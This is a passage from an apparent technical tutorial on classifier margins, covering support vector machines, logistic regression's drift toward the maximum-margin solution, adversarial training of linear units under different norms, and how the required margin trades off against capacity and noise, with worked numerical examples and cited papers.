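Solving this problem maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, even though no distance appears in it. Any separating boundary can be described by many sets of weights that differ only in scale. If we choose the scale that makes the smallest value of ys exactly 1, the nearest example is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. The boundary with the shortest weight vector is therefore the one farthest from its nearest example. Boser and colleagues describe this as fixing the product of the distance and the length of the weight vector at 1.

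The four-corner example can be solved by hand. The requirements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and −w₁ − w₂ + b ≥ 1, and adding them gives b ≥ 1. The requirement at (−1, 1), where the label is −1, is w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 + b, so w₁ − w₂ must be at least 2. The shortest weights that satisfy this are (1, −1), with length √2, and b = 1 then meets all four requirements. So no boundary that classifies all four corners correctly can keep them all more than 1/√2, about 0.71, away.

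The solution is a weighted sum of training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Only examples with ys exactly 1 have nonzero multipliers in this sum, and these are the support vectors. In the four-corner example, the weights are 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, −1) − 1 × (−1, 1) = (1, −1). The fourth corner has a decision value of 3, so its multiplier is zero and deleting it would not move the boundary.

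Unlike the perceptron's answer, this one does not depend on the starting weights or the order of the examples, because the problem has a single optimum. Standard quadratic programming software can find it. For large training sets, *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) describes a procedure that works through the data in portions. It solves the problem for the first portion and keeps only the support vectors. It then adds the examples from the next portion that violate the margin requirement, solves again, and continues until it has covered the whole set.

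A program that stores the bias as one more weight must leave it out of ‖w‖ here. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that adding b² to the quantity being minimised changes the solution. For a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (1, 0), the boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between them, with w = (0, 1) and b = −1, at distance 1 from each. Adding b² changes the solution to w = (−0.5, 1) with b = −0.5, and the distance falls to 0.89. The same happens when a margin rule rescales all the weights, including the bias.

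### One outlier and the soft margin

Because the hard margin depends only on the nearest examples, a single bad one can make it much smaller. Suppose a unit has one input, with 50 positive examples at 1 and 50 negative ones at −1. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from every example. Now suppose a mislabeled reading adds a negative example at 0.9. The data are still separable, so the hard-margin solution moves the boundary to 0.95. All 50 positive examples are now only 0.05 from the boundary, and the unit makes no training errors that would reveal the problem.

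The mislabelled example can be identified by its large multiplier. Here the weight jumps from 1 to 20, and the mislabelled example's multiplier is 200, whereas all the multipliers summed to 1 before. Boser and colleagues used this to clean data, ranking the support vectors of a handwritten-digit classifier by their multipliers and inspecting those with the largest. One set of images, taken from actual mail, contained several meaningless or ambiguous patterns, and removing them lowered the error on test images.

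Cortes and Vapnik instead changed the problem so that it tolerates such examples. In principle, one could look for the boundary with the fewest training errors, but they note that this is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. They measure how far each example falls short of the requirement and penalise the total shortfall. In the version most programs now use, the soft-margin support vector machine solves

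minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the shortfall of example i, and the constant C sets how heavily it is penalized. At the optimum each ξᵢ is as small as the requirements allow, which is max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ), the hinge loss. This loss is zero when yᵢsᵢ is at least 1 and increases linearly as yᵢsᵢ falls below 1.

In the example with one mislabelled reading, any C between about 0.01 and 10 leaves the boundary at exactly 0. As C rises further, the boundary moves towards the 50 positive examples, reaching 0.5 when C is 20 and 0.9 when C is 100. When C is 200 or more, the outlier's shortfall is zero and the result is the hard-margin solution again. This threshold of 200 is the outlier's multiplier in the hard-margin solution, because the soft-margin problem differs from the hard-margin one only in that no multiplier can exceed C.

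The hinge loss also gives an update for one example at a time. With n training examples and λ = 1/(Cn), the program first multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If ys was below 1 before this scaling, it then adds ηyx to w and ηy to b. This is the margin rule with γ = 1, except that it also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The shrinking serves the same purpose as rescaling did in the margin rule. The step size η must fall over time for the weights to settle.

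In a soft-margin unit, a distance of at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary is guaranteed only for examples with zero shortfall. The others lie closer to the boundary or on the wrong side, so a report that quotes a distance for such a unit should also give the share of examples with a positive shortfall.

### Logistic regression gets there slowly

Logistic regression contains no margin requirement. It minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training examples, usually by gradient descent, in which each step adds

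ηyx / (1 + e^(ys))

for every example. The divisor is never infinite, so every example keeps pulling on the weights, even when its output is right. On separable data the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Longer weights always lower it, so they grow without limit.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to the hard-margin solution, for any starting point and any sufficiently small constant step. This happens because of the exponential in the divisor. If two examples have decision values 1 and 2, the nearer one's input counts about 2.3 times as much in the update. Once the weights are ten times as long, the values are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the nearest examples have any influence, and the weights become a sum of their inputs, as in the support vector machine.

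The convergence is very slow, however. After t steps, the weights are roughly log t times the hard-margin solution, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current smallest distance and the best possible one shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the gap. If training stops when the loss looks negligible, the margin may still be far from its maximum.

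The loss on held-out examples is an even worse guide. If the hard-margin boundary misclassifies even one of them, the growing weights keep increasing the loss on that example, and the total rises even as the boundary improves. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to classify small colour images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their theorem does not cover networks in which all layers are trained, but the measurements support their advice to monitor the error rate instead of the loss.

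The drift also depends on the optimiser and the loss. In their experiments, momentum did not change the direction, but Adam, which adapts the step for each weight separately, did. On a two-input data set with one input scaled up by 20, Adam had not reached the widest boundary after two million epochs. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that losses whose tails fall off polynomially instead of exponentially do not lead to the widest margin. For the exponential loss, dividing the gradient by its shrinking size closes the gap much faster, in proportion to (log t)/√t.

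Larger steps speed up the fall in loss more reliably than the growth of the margin. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that a constant step of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). But such large steps also produce huge weights. Suppose the widest possible distance is 0.1, no input is longer than 1, and the step size η is a million. After one step from zero, the weights are at least 50,000 long, and they stay that long. An example with a decision value of 20 then adds only about two billionths to the loss, although it may lie just 0.0004 from the boundary. With weights this long, the factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is close to 0 or 1 for most examples, so gradient descent behaves much like the perceptron rule.

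A small penalty on ‖w‖² gives logistic regression a finite solution, and as the penalty approaches zero, the direction of that solution approaches the one with the widest margin. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove that training on worst-case perturbations instead moves the weights towards the boundary with the widest margin around the perturbed examples, still at a logarithmic pace.

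### Data that no boundary separates

If the training set is not linearly separable, the perceptron rule never stops correcting the weights, and at any given moment they may be poor even if a low-error boundary exists. Widrow and Lehr observe that the weight vector tends to shrink towards zero in this case, after which each correction can change the boundary drastically. The vector shrinks because each correction changes its squared length by 2ηys + η²‖x‖². The perceptron corrects only when ys is zero or negative, so the first term is never positive, and when the weights are long it usually outweighs the second, which makes the vector shorter.

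With a dead zone, many corrections happen at positive values of ys and lengthen the weight vector. Mays's rules therefore typically do much better on such data if the dead zone is wide enough. Their weights don't settle either, but Widrow and Lehr report that they usually stay in a region of fairly low error. Keeping a copy of the weights that have done best so far on the whole training set makes the result independent of when training stops.

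When training fails this way, the number of corrections per pass levels off above zero. Examples A and B showed the same pattern on separable data because the step was too large, so a smaller step is the first thing to try. For a unit without a bias, and with input vectors of length at most 1, the limit on the number of corrections gives a firmer test. Starting from zero with γ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and no rescaling, more than 200 corrections prove that no boundary separates the classes with every example at least 0.1 away, and more than 20,000 prove the same for 0.01. No finite count can prove that the data are inseparable, because a boundary with a smaller margin may exist.

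The logistic loss has a finite minimum when the data are thoroughly mixed, but Gong and Li note that gradient descent with large steps can cycle instead of reaching it. The soft-margin problem has a solution for every data set, so a solver's failure to converge suggests a problem with the step size or the software rather than the data.

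## Matching the margin to an adversary's perturbations

The training rules described so far fix the required margin in advance, regardless of how the inputs will be disturbed. Adversarial training instead assumes an adversary who knows the weights and can add to each input vector any change δ of size at most ε in a given norm. It minimises the loss on each example after the worst such change, rather than the loss on the original example. For a single unit, the calculation that gave the distance to the boundary also gives this worst change exactly, whereas most models require a search that may miss it.

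### The worst-case hinge loss

A change δ alters the functional margin ys by y(w·δ). This is never lower than −εD(w), where D(w) is the dual norm of the weights without the bias, and some change of size ε reaches that limit. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys) never falls when ys falls, so the change that lowers ys the most also does the most damage. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − ys + εD(w)).

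The adversarial loss is zero only if ys is at least 1 + εD(w), so adversarial training of a linear unit is margin training with a required margin that grows with the weights.

The growing requirement removes the loophole of scaling up the weights. If m is the example's distance to the boundary, counted as negative when the output is wrong, then ys = mD(w) and the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − (m − ε)D(w)).

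Scaling up the weights and bias lowers this loss for examples more than ε from the boundary and raises it for closer ones. In the four-corner example with weights (1, −1) and bias 1, the corner (1, 1) is 0.5 from the boundary in the maximum norm, and D(w) is 2. With ε = 0.3, the loss is 0.6, and multiplying the weights and bias by 2.5 reduces it to zero. With ε = 0.6, the loss is 1.2, and scaling up increases it. The ordinary hinge loss is zero for both values of ε.

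A training program needs one extra line. For the maximum norm, it replaces x with x − yε sign(w), where sign(w) is the list of the signs of the weights, and then applies the usual hinge update to the result. If the perturbed example falls short of the margin, w becomes

w + η(yx − ε sign(w)).

The second term moves every nonzero weight towards zero by ηε. An input keeps its weight only if its value times the label averages at least ε over the examples that trigger corrections, which is enough to offset this shrinkage.

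Adding random noise to the training inputs is a poor substitute because random changes mostly cancel out when the weights are spread over many inputs, as in the rounding example.

### Threes, sevens and the number of inputs

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this attack widely known. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of the images, and 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

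Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can be vulnerable to small input changes if it has enough inputs. If a unit has n weights of average size a, changing every input by ε can move the decision value by εan, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. In earlier explanations, the vulnerability came from the non-linearity of neural networks, which a linear classifier does not have.

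Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that if the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes, the decision value also grows with n, so the ratio between it and the change caused by the perturbation stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the same digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the test digits required changes of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16, even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

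They also built a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples in the usual sense. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained unit ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An adversary has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a human would then also place the image between the classes.

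The distance formula resolves the disagreement. A unit withstands a per-input change of up to |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and the argument from dimension is based only on the divisor. If the decision value stays at 0.05 and the weights keep the same Euclidean length, adding inputs does make the unit more fragile, as the earlier calculation with 10,000 inputs showed. But if each added input also contributes its share of the evidence, |s| grows too and the unit doesn't become more fragile. The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to fragility, and the 99% figure depends on both the weights that training found and the size of the attack, which was a quarter of the full pixel range.

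For logistic regression, the worst-case loss follows in the same way as for the hinge:

ln(1 + e^(−ys + εD(w))).

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies the penalty by the label, which is correct for examples labelled +1 but would reward large weights for those labelled −1. They compare the worst-case loss with ordinary logistic regression plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1 weight decay). The penalty in the worst-case loss is inside the logarithm, so it fades for examples that already have plenty of margin, while the weight decay penalty is added outside and never fades. They therefore call weight decay the more pessimistic of the two.

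Weight decay reduces errors under attack, whether or not it is pessimistic. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment with threes and sevens. They initialized the weights to the average three minus the average seven, the direction that gives the largest average Euclidean distance, and then trained only on unperturbed images with a penalty on the squared weights. The error rate under the same attack was 59% instead of 99%, but the error rate on clean images was 4% instead of 1.6%.

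### One budget shared by all examples

A penalty outside the loss also corresponds to an adversary, though one with a different kind of budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved this for the support vector machine in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. Their adversary may perturb all the training examples, but the sizes of the changes must add up to no more than a total budget c. If no boundary separates the training set, then for every choice of weights and bias

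worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + cD(w).

Minimising the worst case is then the same as training with the penalty cD(w).

The proof has two steps. First, moving example i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖D(w), so the whole budget can add at most cD(w). Second, because the data are not separable, some example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is already rising at its full rate. Using the entire budget on that example adds exactly cD(w).

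The second step also explains why an adversary who may attack only one example, by up to c, leads to the same penalty. The theorem covers many other sets of perturbations between these two. The set of changes allowed for a single example must be bounded, include the zero change, and let the adversary push the decision value equally far in both directions. Balls and ellipsoids centred on zero qualify, but a polytope that is not symmetric about zero may not.

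The equality fails when the data are separable. For a unit with one input, a positive example at 1, a negative example at −1 and a budget of 0.5, the penalised problem has a single solution, with weight 1 and the boundary at 0. In the robust problem, any boundary strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of zero once the weight is large enough, because the adversary's budget is too small to move any example into the margin. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

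The soft-margin support vector machine penalises ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖, but the two problems give the same set of solutions as their constants vary. Setting the slopes equal gives the budget implicit in a trained machine, c = ‖w‖/C. Suppose a unit with one input has 50 positive examples at 1, 50 negative ones at −1, and one example at 1.2 mislabelled as negative. With C = 1, the solution is a weight of 1 and a boundary at 0, so the budget is 1. The adversary can use it to move the mislabelled example by 1 or all 101 examples by about 0.01 each. Either way, the total loss rises from 2.2 to 3.2.

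An adversary with a budget of 1 for each example could raise the same loss to 103.2. Xu and colleagues note that replacing a shared budget c with separate budgets of c for m examples can multiply the penalty by as much as m. They consider this far too conservative for noise, and suggest instead choosing c so that the total disturbance stays below c with, say, 95% probability. The loss on the noisy data is then no higher than the penalised loss, with at least that probability. In the example, noise with an average size of 0.01 adds up to about 1 over the 101 inputs.

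Someone who can tamper with every input the unit receives in use has a separate budget for each one, so the shared budget is the wrong model for that threat. If the training set above contained ten copies of each example, C = 1 would still give the same unit and the same total budget, but each example's share would fall to 0.001, even though the 100 correctly labelled positions would still lie at distance 1 from the boundary. The equivalence explains why a penalty on the weights gives some protection, but neither C nor c gives the size of the change to a single input that the unit withstands, which still has to be found by computing the distances.

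### Perturbing features instead of inputs

Support vector machines are often kernel machines, which replace each input x with a list of features Φ(x) and train a linear unit on it. The list may be infinitely long, but the program uses only the products Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which a kernel function supplies, so it never has to write out the features. The Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x − x′‖²/2), for example, is 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

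The equivalence carries over to kernel machines, but the budget is then measured in feature space, while an adversary changes inputs. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues stated a theorem that would have converted an input budget into a feature-space budget exactly. They claimed that, for kernels that decrease with distance, the largest decision value an input change of length up to r can produce equals the largest that a feature change of length up to √(2k(0) − 2k(r)) can produce, where k(r) is the kernel's value at distance r.

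Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted the theorem with a counterexample. With the Gaussian kernel, every feature list has length 1, so if the weights are w = Φ(x), the decision value at x is 1. No input change can raise this value, because the kernel is never greater than 1, but a feature change along w can. For r = 1, the theorem allows a feature change of length 0.89, which raises the decision value to 1.89.

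The proof assumed that some input's features come arbitrarily close to any point of the feature space. This is false, because all inputs' features have length 1. As Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out, none of the other results relies on this theorem. Half of the theorem still holds, because a feature change of the stated length can always change the decision value at least as much as the input change can. In the same example, an input change of length 1 can lower the decision value from 1 to 0.61, and the feature change can lower it to 0.11. A guarantee against feature changes therefore also holds for input changes, but it may be very conservative.

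Even this half requires features that vary smoothly with the input. Xu and colleagues describe a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. The slightest change to an input then moves its features by √2, and the machine outputs the sign of its bias on any input outside the training set. The same problem arises whenever earlier layers compute the features.

### When the norms do not match

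If the training data are separable and the adversary can move each example by at most ε in Euclidean distance, hard-margin adversarial training finds the same boundary as an ordinary support vector machine. The adversary reduces every example's distance to the boundary by ε, so the boundary that maximizes the smallest distance stays the same, and only the weight vector gets longer. Under any other norm, the boundary can move.

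A data set from Feng and Paudice illustrates this. It has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and the unit has no bias. The table gives the smallest change that brings either example to the boundary. Each of the three weight directions is the best possible for one of the norms.

| Direction of the weights | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | Sum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
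| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1) | 0.530 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

The support vector machine has weights (2, 1). An adversary who can move each input by 0.45 can change the first example to (0.05, −0.2), where the decision value is −0.1, so the output flips. With weights (1, 0), the decision value stays positive, at 0.05. The second input is only 0.25 in the first example, so any weight on it adds less to the decision value than a change of 0.45 can take away.

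Adversarial training with a small ε makes the unit resist changes of that size, but not necessarily the largest changes it could resist. In this data set the first example determines the boundary, and a lemma of Feng and Paudice for single examples gives the direction, which is found by subtracting ε from the size of each input and setting any negative result to zero. With ε = 0.1 the direction is (8, 3), which withstands changes of up to 0.43 per input. With ε = 0.2 it is (6, 1), which withstands up to 0.46. From ε = 0.25 upwards it is (1, 0). To make the unit resist the largest changes it can, one minimises the sum of the absolute weights subject to ys ≥ 1, a linear programme that any standard solver handles.

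With more inputs, the mismatch can reduce robustness much more. Suppose that in every example the first input times the label is 0.5 and each of the other 99 inputs times the label is 0.1. The widest Euclidean boundary uses all 100 inputs and lies 1.11 from each example, but a change of 0.12 per input reaches it. A unit that uses only the first input withstands any change smaller than 0.5 per input, but its boundary lies only 0.5 from each example in Euclidean distance.

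Galloway and colleagues also trained units from scratch on the threes and sevens, using the same coefficient for a penalty on the absolute weights and a penalty on the squared weights. The attack with 0.25 per pixel caused 43% errors with the absolute penalty and 64% with the squared penalty, while both units made about 4% errors on clean images. The absolute penalty matches this attack because the sum of the absolute weights is the dual of the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel. The comparison is weak evidence, because it comes from one run at one coefficient, and equal coefficients do not make the two penalties equally strong. Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer the squared penalty because they worry that tuning a classifier to one type of attack could leave it open to others.

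If the disturbance is noise rather than an attack, the data can help choose the norm. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and looking at the directions and sizes of the differences. They also point out that the common practice of scaling all inputs to the same variance amounts to assuming that inputs that vary more are also noisier.

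### Where gradient descent ends up, and how slowly

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the worst-case logistic loss in 2014, but they did not work out which boundary training on it would reach. As mentioned earlier, Feng and Paudice showed that for a maximum-norm adversary, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin around the perturbed examples. Their result holds for any constant step size, provided some boundary separates the examples even after the worst changes. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed steps that become exponentially small as the number of inputs grows.

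After t steps, the remaining error in the direction is at most a constant times ln ln t / ln t, because the component of the weights along the limiting direction grows at least in proportion to ln t, while the perpendicular component grows no faster than ln ln t. The two-example data set with ε = 0.25 shows that no better rate holds in general. There the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, although the limiting direction lies entirely along the first.

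In practice this is slow. With a step size of 1, the first step gives the direction (4, 3), which withstands 0.39 per input. After a thousand steps the figure is about 0.44, and after a million about 0.46, still short of the 0.5 that the limiting direction withstands. For a single unit there is no need to wait. The problem

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to ys − εD(w) ≥ 1 for every training example

is convex, and for these two examples its solution is (4, 0).

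The loss can also fall slowly. For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a suitably large step size reduces the loss to roughly 1/T² within T steps. Feng and Paudice prove that no such guarantee holds for every data set in the adversarial case. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/ε, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is at least ln(1 + ε/192) for every step size, even though some weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

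The data set is a single example, with a first input of 2 and 16T⁴ further inputs of 1/(4T²) each. The small inputs are below ε, so their weights should be zero. But the penalty pushes each weight toward zero by the same amount however small the weight is, so one step carries it past zero and a later step carries it back. Each of these weights is tiny, but together they add more to the penalty than the first input gains. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but also slow the growth of the first weight.

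This result mainly limits what can be proved for all data sets at once. For ε = 0.25, the construction needs at least 257 steps and about 70 billion inputs, and it guarantees a loss of only 0.0013. On any fixed data set that meets the separation condition, the loss still goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The overshooting itself can occur on much smaller problems. On the constructed data sets, the worst-case loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues, so a late rise in a training log does not prove there is a bug. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step. A program can prevent the overshoot by setting a weight to zero whenever a step would carry it past zero, and leaving it there as long as the data pull on it less strongly than the penalty does. On the constructed data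 sets, only the first weight would then keep growing.

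## Choosing the size of the margin

Training with a margin requires choosing the margin γ, or an adversary's budget ε, in advance. If the value is too small, ordinary disturbances still flip the output. If it is too large, either no weights meet the requirement or meeting it reduces accuracy.

### The limit set by the closest pair

Suppose the dual norm of the weights is 1, so that γ is a distance, and that two training inputs, x⁺ with label +1 and x⁻ with label −1, both meet the requirement. Then

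w·x⁺ + b ≥ γ and w·x⁻ + b ≤ −γ.

Subtracting one inequality from the other gives w·(x⁺ − x⁻) ≥ 2γ. By Hölder's inequality, the left side is at most the size of x⁺ − x⁻. The two inputs must therefore be at least 2γ apart, so γ cannot exceed half the distance between the closest pair of training inputs with opposite labels. This limit also applies to more flexible classifiers, because if the two inputs were closer than 2γ, the point halfway between them would be within γ of both and the classifier would have to give it both outputs.

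A program can find the closest pair of readings with opposite labels before training. If two nearly identical readings, 0.01 apart, have opposite labels, γ can be at most 0.005, and those two labels are worth checking first.

The limit is not always attainable. In the four-corner example, the closest corners with different outputs are 2 apart, which would allow a γ of 1, but the best boundary achieves only 0.71. The same proof gives a tighter limit, because it also works for weighted averages of the inputs in each class. The average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is the centre of the square, which is 1.41 from the top left corner, so γ can be at most half of that, or 0.71. If diagonally opposite corners share an output, both classes average to the centre and the limit is zero, even though inputs with different outputs are at least 2 apart.

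### How many patterns a margin leaves room for

Even when no two inputs are close together, a large margin limits how many examples a unit can fit. The British physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated this limit in the late 1980s for random data. Each of N inputs is +1 or −1 at random, each label is a coin toss, and the unit has weights of Euclidean length 1 and no bias. Physicists call the required margin κ in this setting. For large N, weights that meet it on αN patterns almost certainly exist if α is below

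α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, with t running from −κ to ∞,

and almost certainly do not if α is above it. Here φ is the standard normal density.

The value of κ depends on how the inputs and weights are scaled. An input vector of N values ±1 has length √N, and each weight in a weight vector of length 1 is typically about 1/√N in size. An untrained unit's decision values therefore have a standard deviation of 1 whatever N is, so a κ of 1 is one standard deviation. Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, lets the squared weights add up to N and divides the weighted sum of the inputs by √N, which gives the same κ. For input vectors rescaled to length 1, the equivalent γ is κ/√N, or 0.01 when κ is 1 and N is 10,000.

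The integral is the average squared shortfall of an untrained unit, whose decision values, multiplied by the labels, follow the normal curve. The shortfall is the amount by which such a value falls below κ, or zero if it does not. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, gives a short proof that compares the length of the vector of shortfalls for all the patterns with √N, the typical length of a vector of N random normal numbers. Once the vector of shortfalls is longer, no weights can give every pattern a margin of κ. At κ = 0 half the patterns have the wrong sign and the average squared shortfall is 1/2, so a unit can fit two patterns per weight. At κ = 1 the average is 1.92, and the unit can fit only 0.52 patterns per weight.

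Gardner worked with the fraction of all possible weight vectors that meet the requirement. As Cruciani explains, solutions differ widely when there are few patterns and become more alike as patterns are added, until they all coincide at the limit. Gardner's calculation relied on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that had no rigorous foundation at the time. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, confirmed the formula numerically by training units on random patterns and extrapolating to large N, and mathematicians later proved it.

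The formula assumes random data. In real data, similar examples often share a label, which allows a wider margin than the formula predicts, while near-duplicates with opposite labels force a narrower one. The formula is still useful as a baseline. A unit with 10,000 inputs could reach κ = 1 on 5,000 examples even if their labels were random.

### What the margin means in wrong bits

For inputs of ±1, the natural disturbance is a wrong bit, which moves the decision value by twice the size of that bit's weight. With 10,000 weights of equal size, each is 0.01, so one wrong bit moves the value by 0.02, and 50 well-chosen wrong bits reduce a decision value of 1 to zero. Krauth and Mézard give the general rule that if no weight is larger than 1/√N, the output withstands up to κ√N/2 wrong bits.

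Random changes do far less harm, because nearly half of them push the decision value away from zero. If 500 random bits change, the value falls by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and ends up on the wrong side of zero about 2% of the time.

| Margin κ | Patterns per weight | Patterns for 10,000 inputs | Chosen bit changes that reach zero | Outputs flipped by 500 random changes |
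|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9,600 | 25 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 5,200 | 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.002% |

The last two columns are for a pattern exactly at the required margin. Raising κ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the number of patterns the unit can learn by a little under half, but it also reduces random flips by a factor of seven or eight.

Equal weights protect best against chosen changes. If the weights followed a bell curve with the same Euclidean length, an adversary who changed the inputs with the largest weights would need only about 16 changes instead of 50. The figure for random changes would stay at about 2%. To guard against chosen changes, training should therefore limit the largest weight rather than the Euclidean length. Krauth and Mézard compared the two approaches on 40 random patterns with 80 inputs. A linear programme that limits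 the largest weight guaranteed a correct output with about 3.3 wrong bits on average, compared with 1.7 for a rule aimed at the Euclidean margin.

### When the widest margin is the wrong aim

A support vector machine finds the widest margin. This is the right choice when disturbances are small compared with the margin, because nearly all output flips then occur on the examples nearest the boundary. Under stronger noise, the output occasionally flips for every example, and moving the boundary away from the nearest one can cause more flips among the others than it prevents.

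Suppose a unit has two inputs, no bias and 100 training examples labelled +1, of which 99 are at (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1). Weights of (0.71, 0.71) give the widest margin, with every example 0.71 from the boundary. Adding up the examples instead gives weights in the direction (99, 1), which put 99 examples almost 1 from the boundary and the last 0.01 from it. The table shows the expected share of examples whose classification flips when Gaussian noise is added to each input. Angles are measured from the first axis.

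| Noise σ | Widest margin (45°) | Sum of examples (0.6°) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.46% | under 0.01% (42°) |
| 0.3 | 0.92% | 0.53% | 0.20% (24°) |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 2.74% | 2.72% (4°) |

As the noise grows, the best weight direction shifts from the one with the widest margin to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This sum is known as the Hebb rule. Krauth and Mézard describe the difference geometrically, treating the inputs multiplied by their labels as arrows of equal length. The direction with the widest margin is the axis of the narrowest cone that holds all the arrows, while the Hebb rule takes their average direction. A large cluster of similar patterns pulls the average towards itself, so the Hebb rule does badly on correlated patterns.

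Wong and Sherrington worked out this shift for random patterns in 1990. Suppose each bit changes with probability r and the weights have length 1. A pattern with decision value s (taken as positive when the output is right) then gives the wrong output with probability

Φ(−(1 − 2r)s / (2√(r(1 − r)))).

For s = 1 and r = 5%, this probability is 2%, the same as for 500 random changes in 10,000 bits. The weights can be chosen to minimise its average over the training patterns. As the noise level r used in this minimisation approaches zero, the solution approaches the weights with the widest margin. When r is close to 50%, the solution is the Hebb rule, and intermediate levels give other solutions. The weights that give the fewest wrong outputs at any noise level during use are those optimised for that level.

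This happens because r changes how much each pattern influences the weights relative to the others. At r = 1%, a pattern with a decision value of 0.5 has about 9,000 times as much influence as one with a value of 1, so the patterns nearest the decision boundary determine the result. At r = 5% the ratio is about 5, and at r = 25% it is 1.13, so the patterns have nearly equal influence.

On random patterns, the Hebb rule does better than the widest margin only when there is a lot of noise. With half as many patterns as inputs, a unit trained with the Hebb rule misclassifies 8% of its own training patterns even without noise, whereas the unit with the widest margin (κ = 1.03) classifies them all correctly. The Hebb rule gives fewer errors only when more than about 18% of the bits are wrong, and at that noise level both units misclassify about 18% of the noisy patterns. For a unit that has to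 be reliable, the widest margin is usually a sound starting point, provided that a few odd examples do not determine it.

In *Training neural networks with structured noise improves classification and generalization*, Benedetti and Ventura (2023) tested whether a simple training rule finds these solutions. The rule, which Gardner and two colleagues proposed in 1989, randomly corrupts a training pattern and applies the perceptron correction if the output is wrong. In a network of 100 units storing 30 patterns, the rule reduced the average error to the minimum that Wong and Sherrington had calculated. The step size had to shrink along with the weights, or the error eventually rose again.

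Their network feeds its outputs back as inputs, so it can repair a corrupted pattern over several rounds. In most conditions, it could repair less corruption when trained with noise than when trained with a support vector machine. Noisy training did better only when the network stored many patterns, and the network then no longer recalled all of them perfectly. Any fixed amount of random noise in training leaves some patterns on the wrong side of the boundary.

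The kind of noise also matters. Benedetti and Ventura show that training on heavily corrupted patterns can still give a network nearly the widest possible margin, if the program selects patterns whose corrections raise the decision values closest to zero. A network of 100 units trained this way perfectly recalled up to about 80 patterns. It also repaired corrupted patterns more often than a support vector machine did, though networks this small may not be representative.

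Some rules, such as the Widrow–Hoff rule, pull every decision value towards a fixed target. For these rules, averaging the squared error over independent noise of variance σ² on each input adds σ²‖w‖² to the error, so the noise acts as a penalty on the squared weights. In 2002, van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove derived an explicit expression for the final weights of a network trained with such noise, and found that it repaired more corruption than one trained without noise. Even slight noise made the final weights independent of the starting weights, but training took longer when the noise was weaker.

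### What robustness costs when classes overlap

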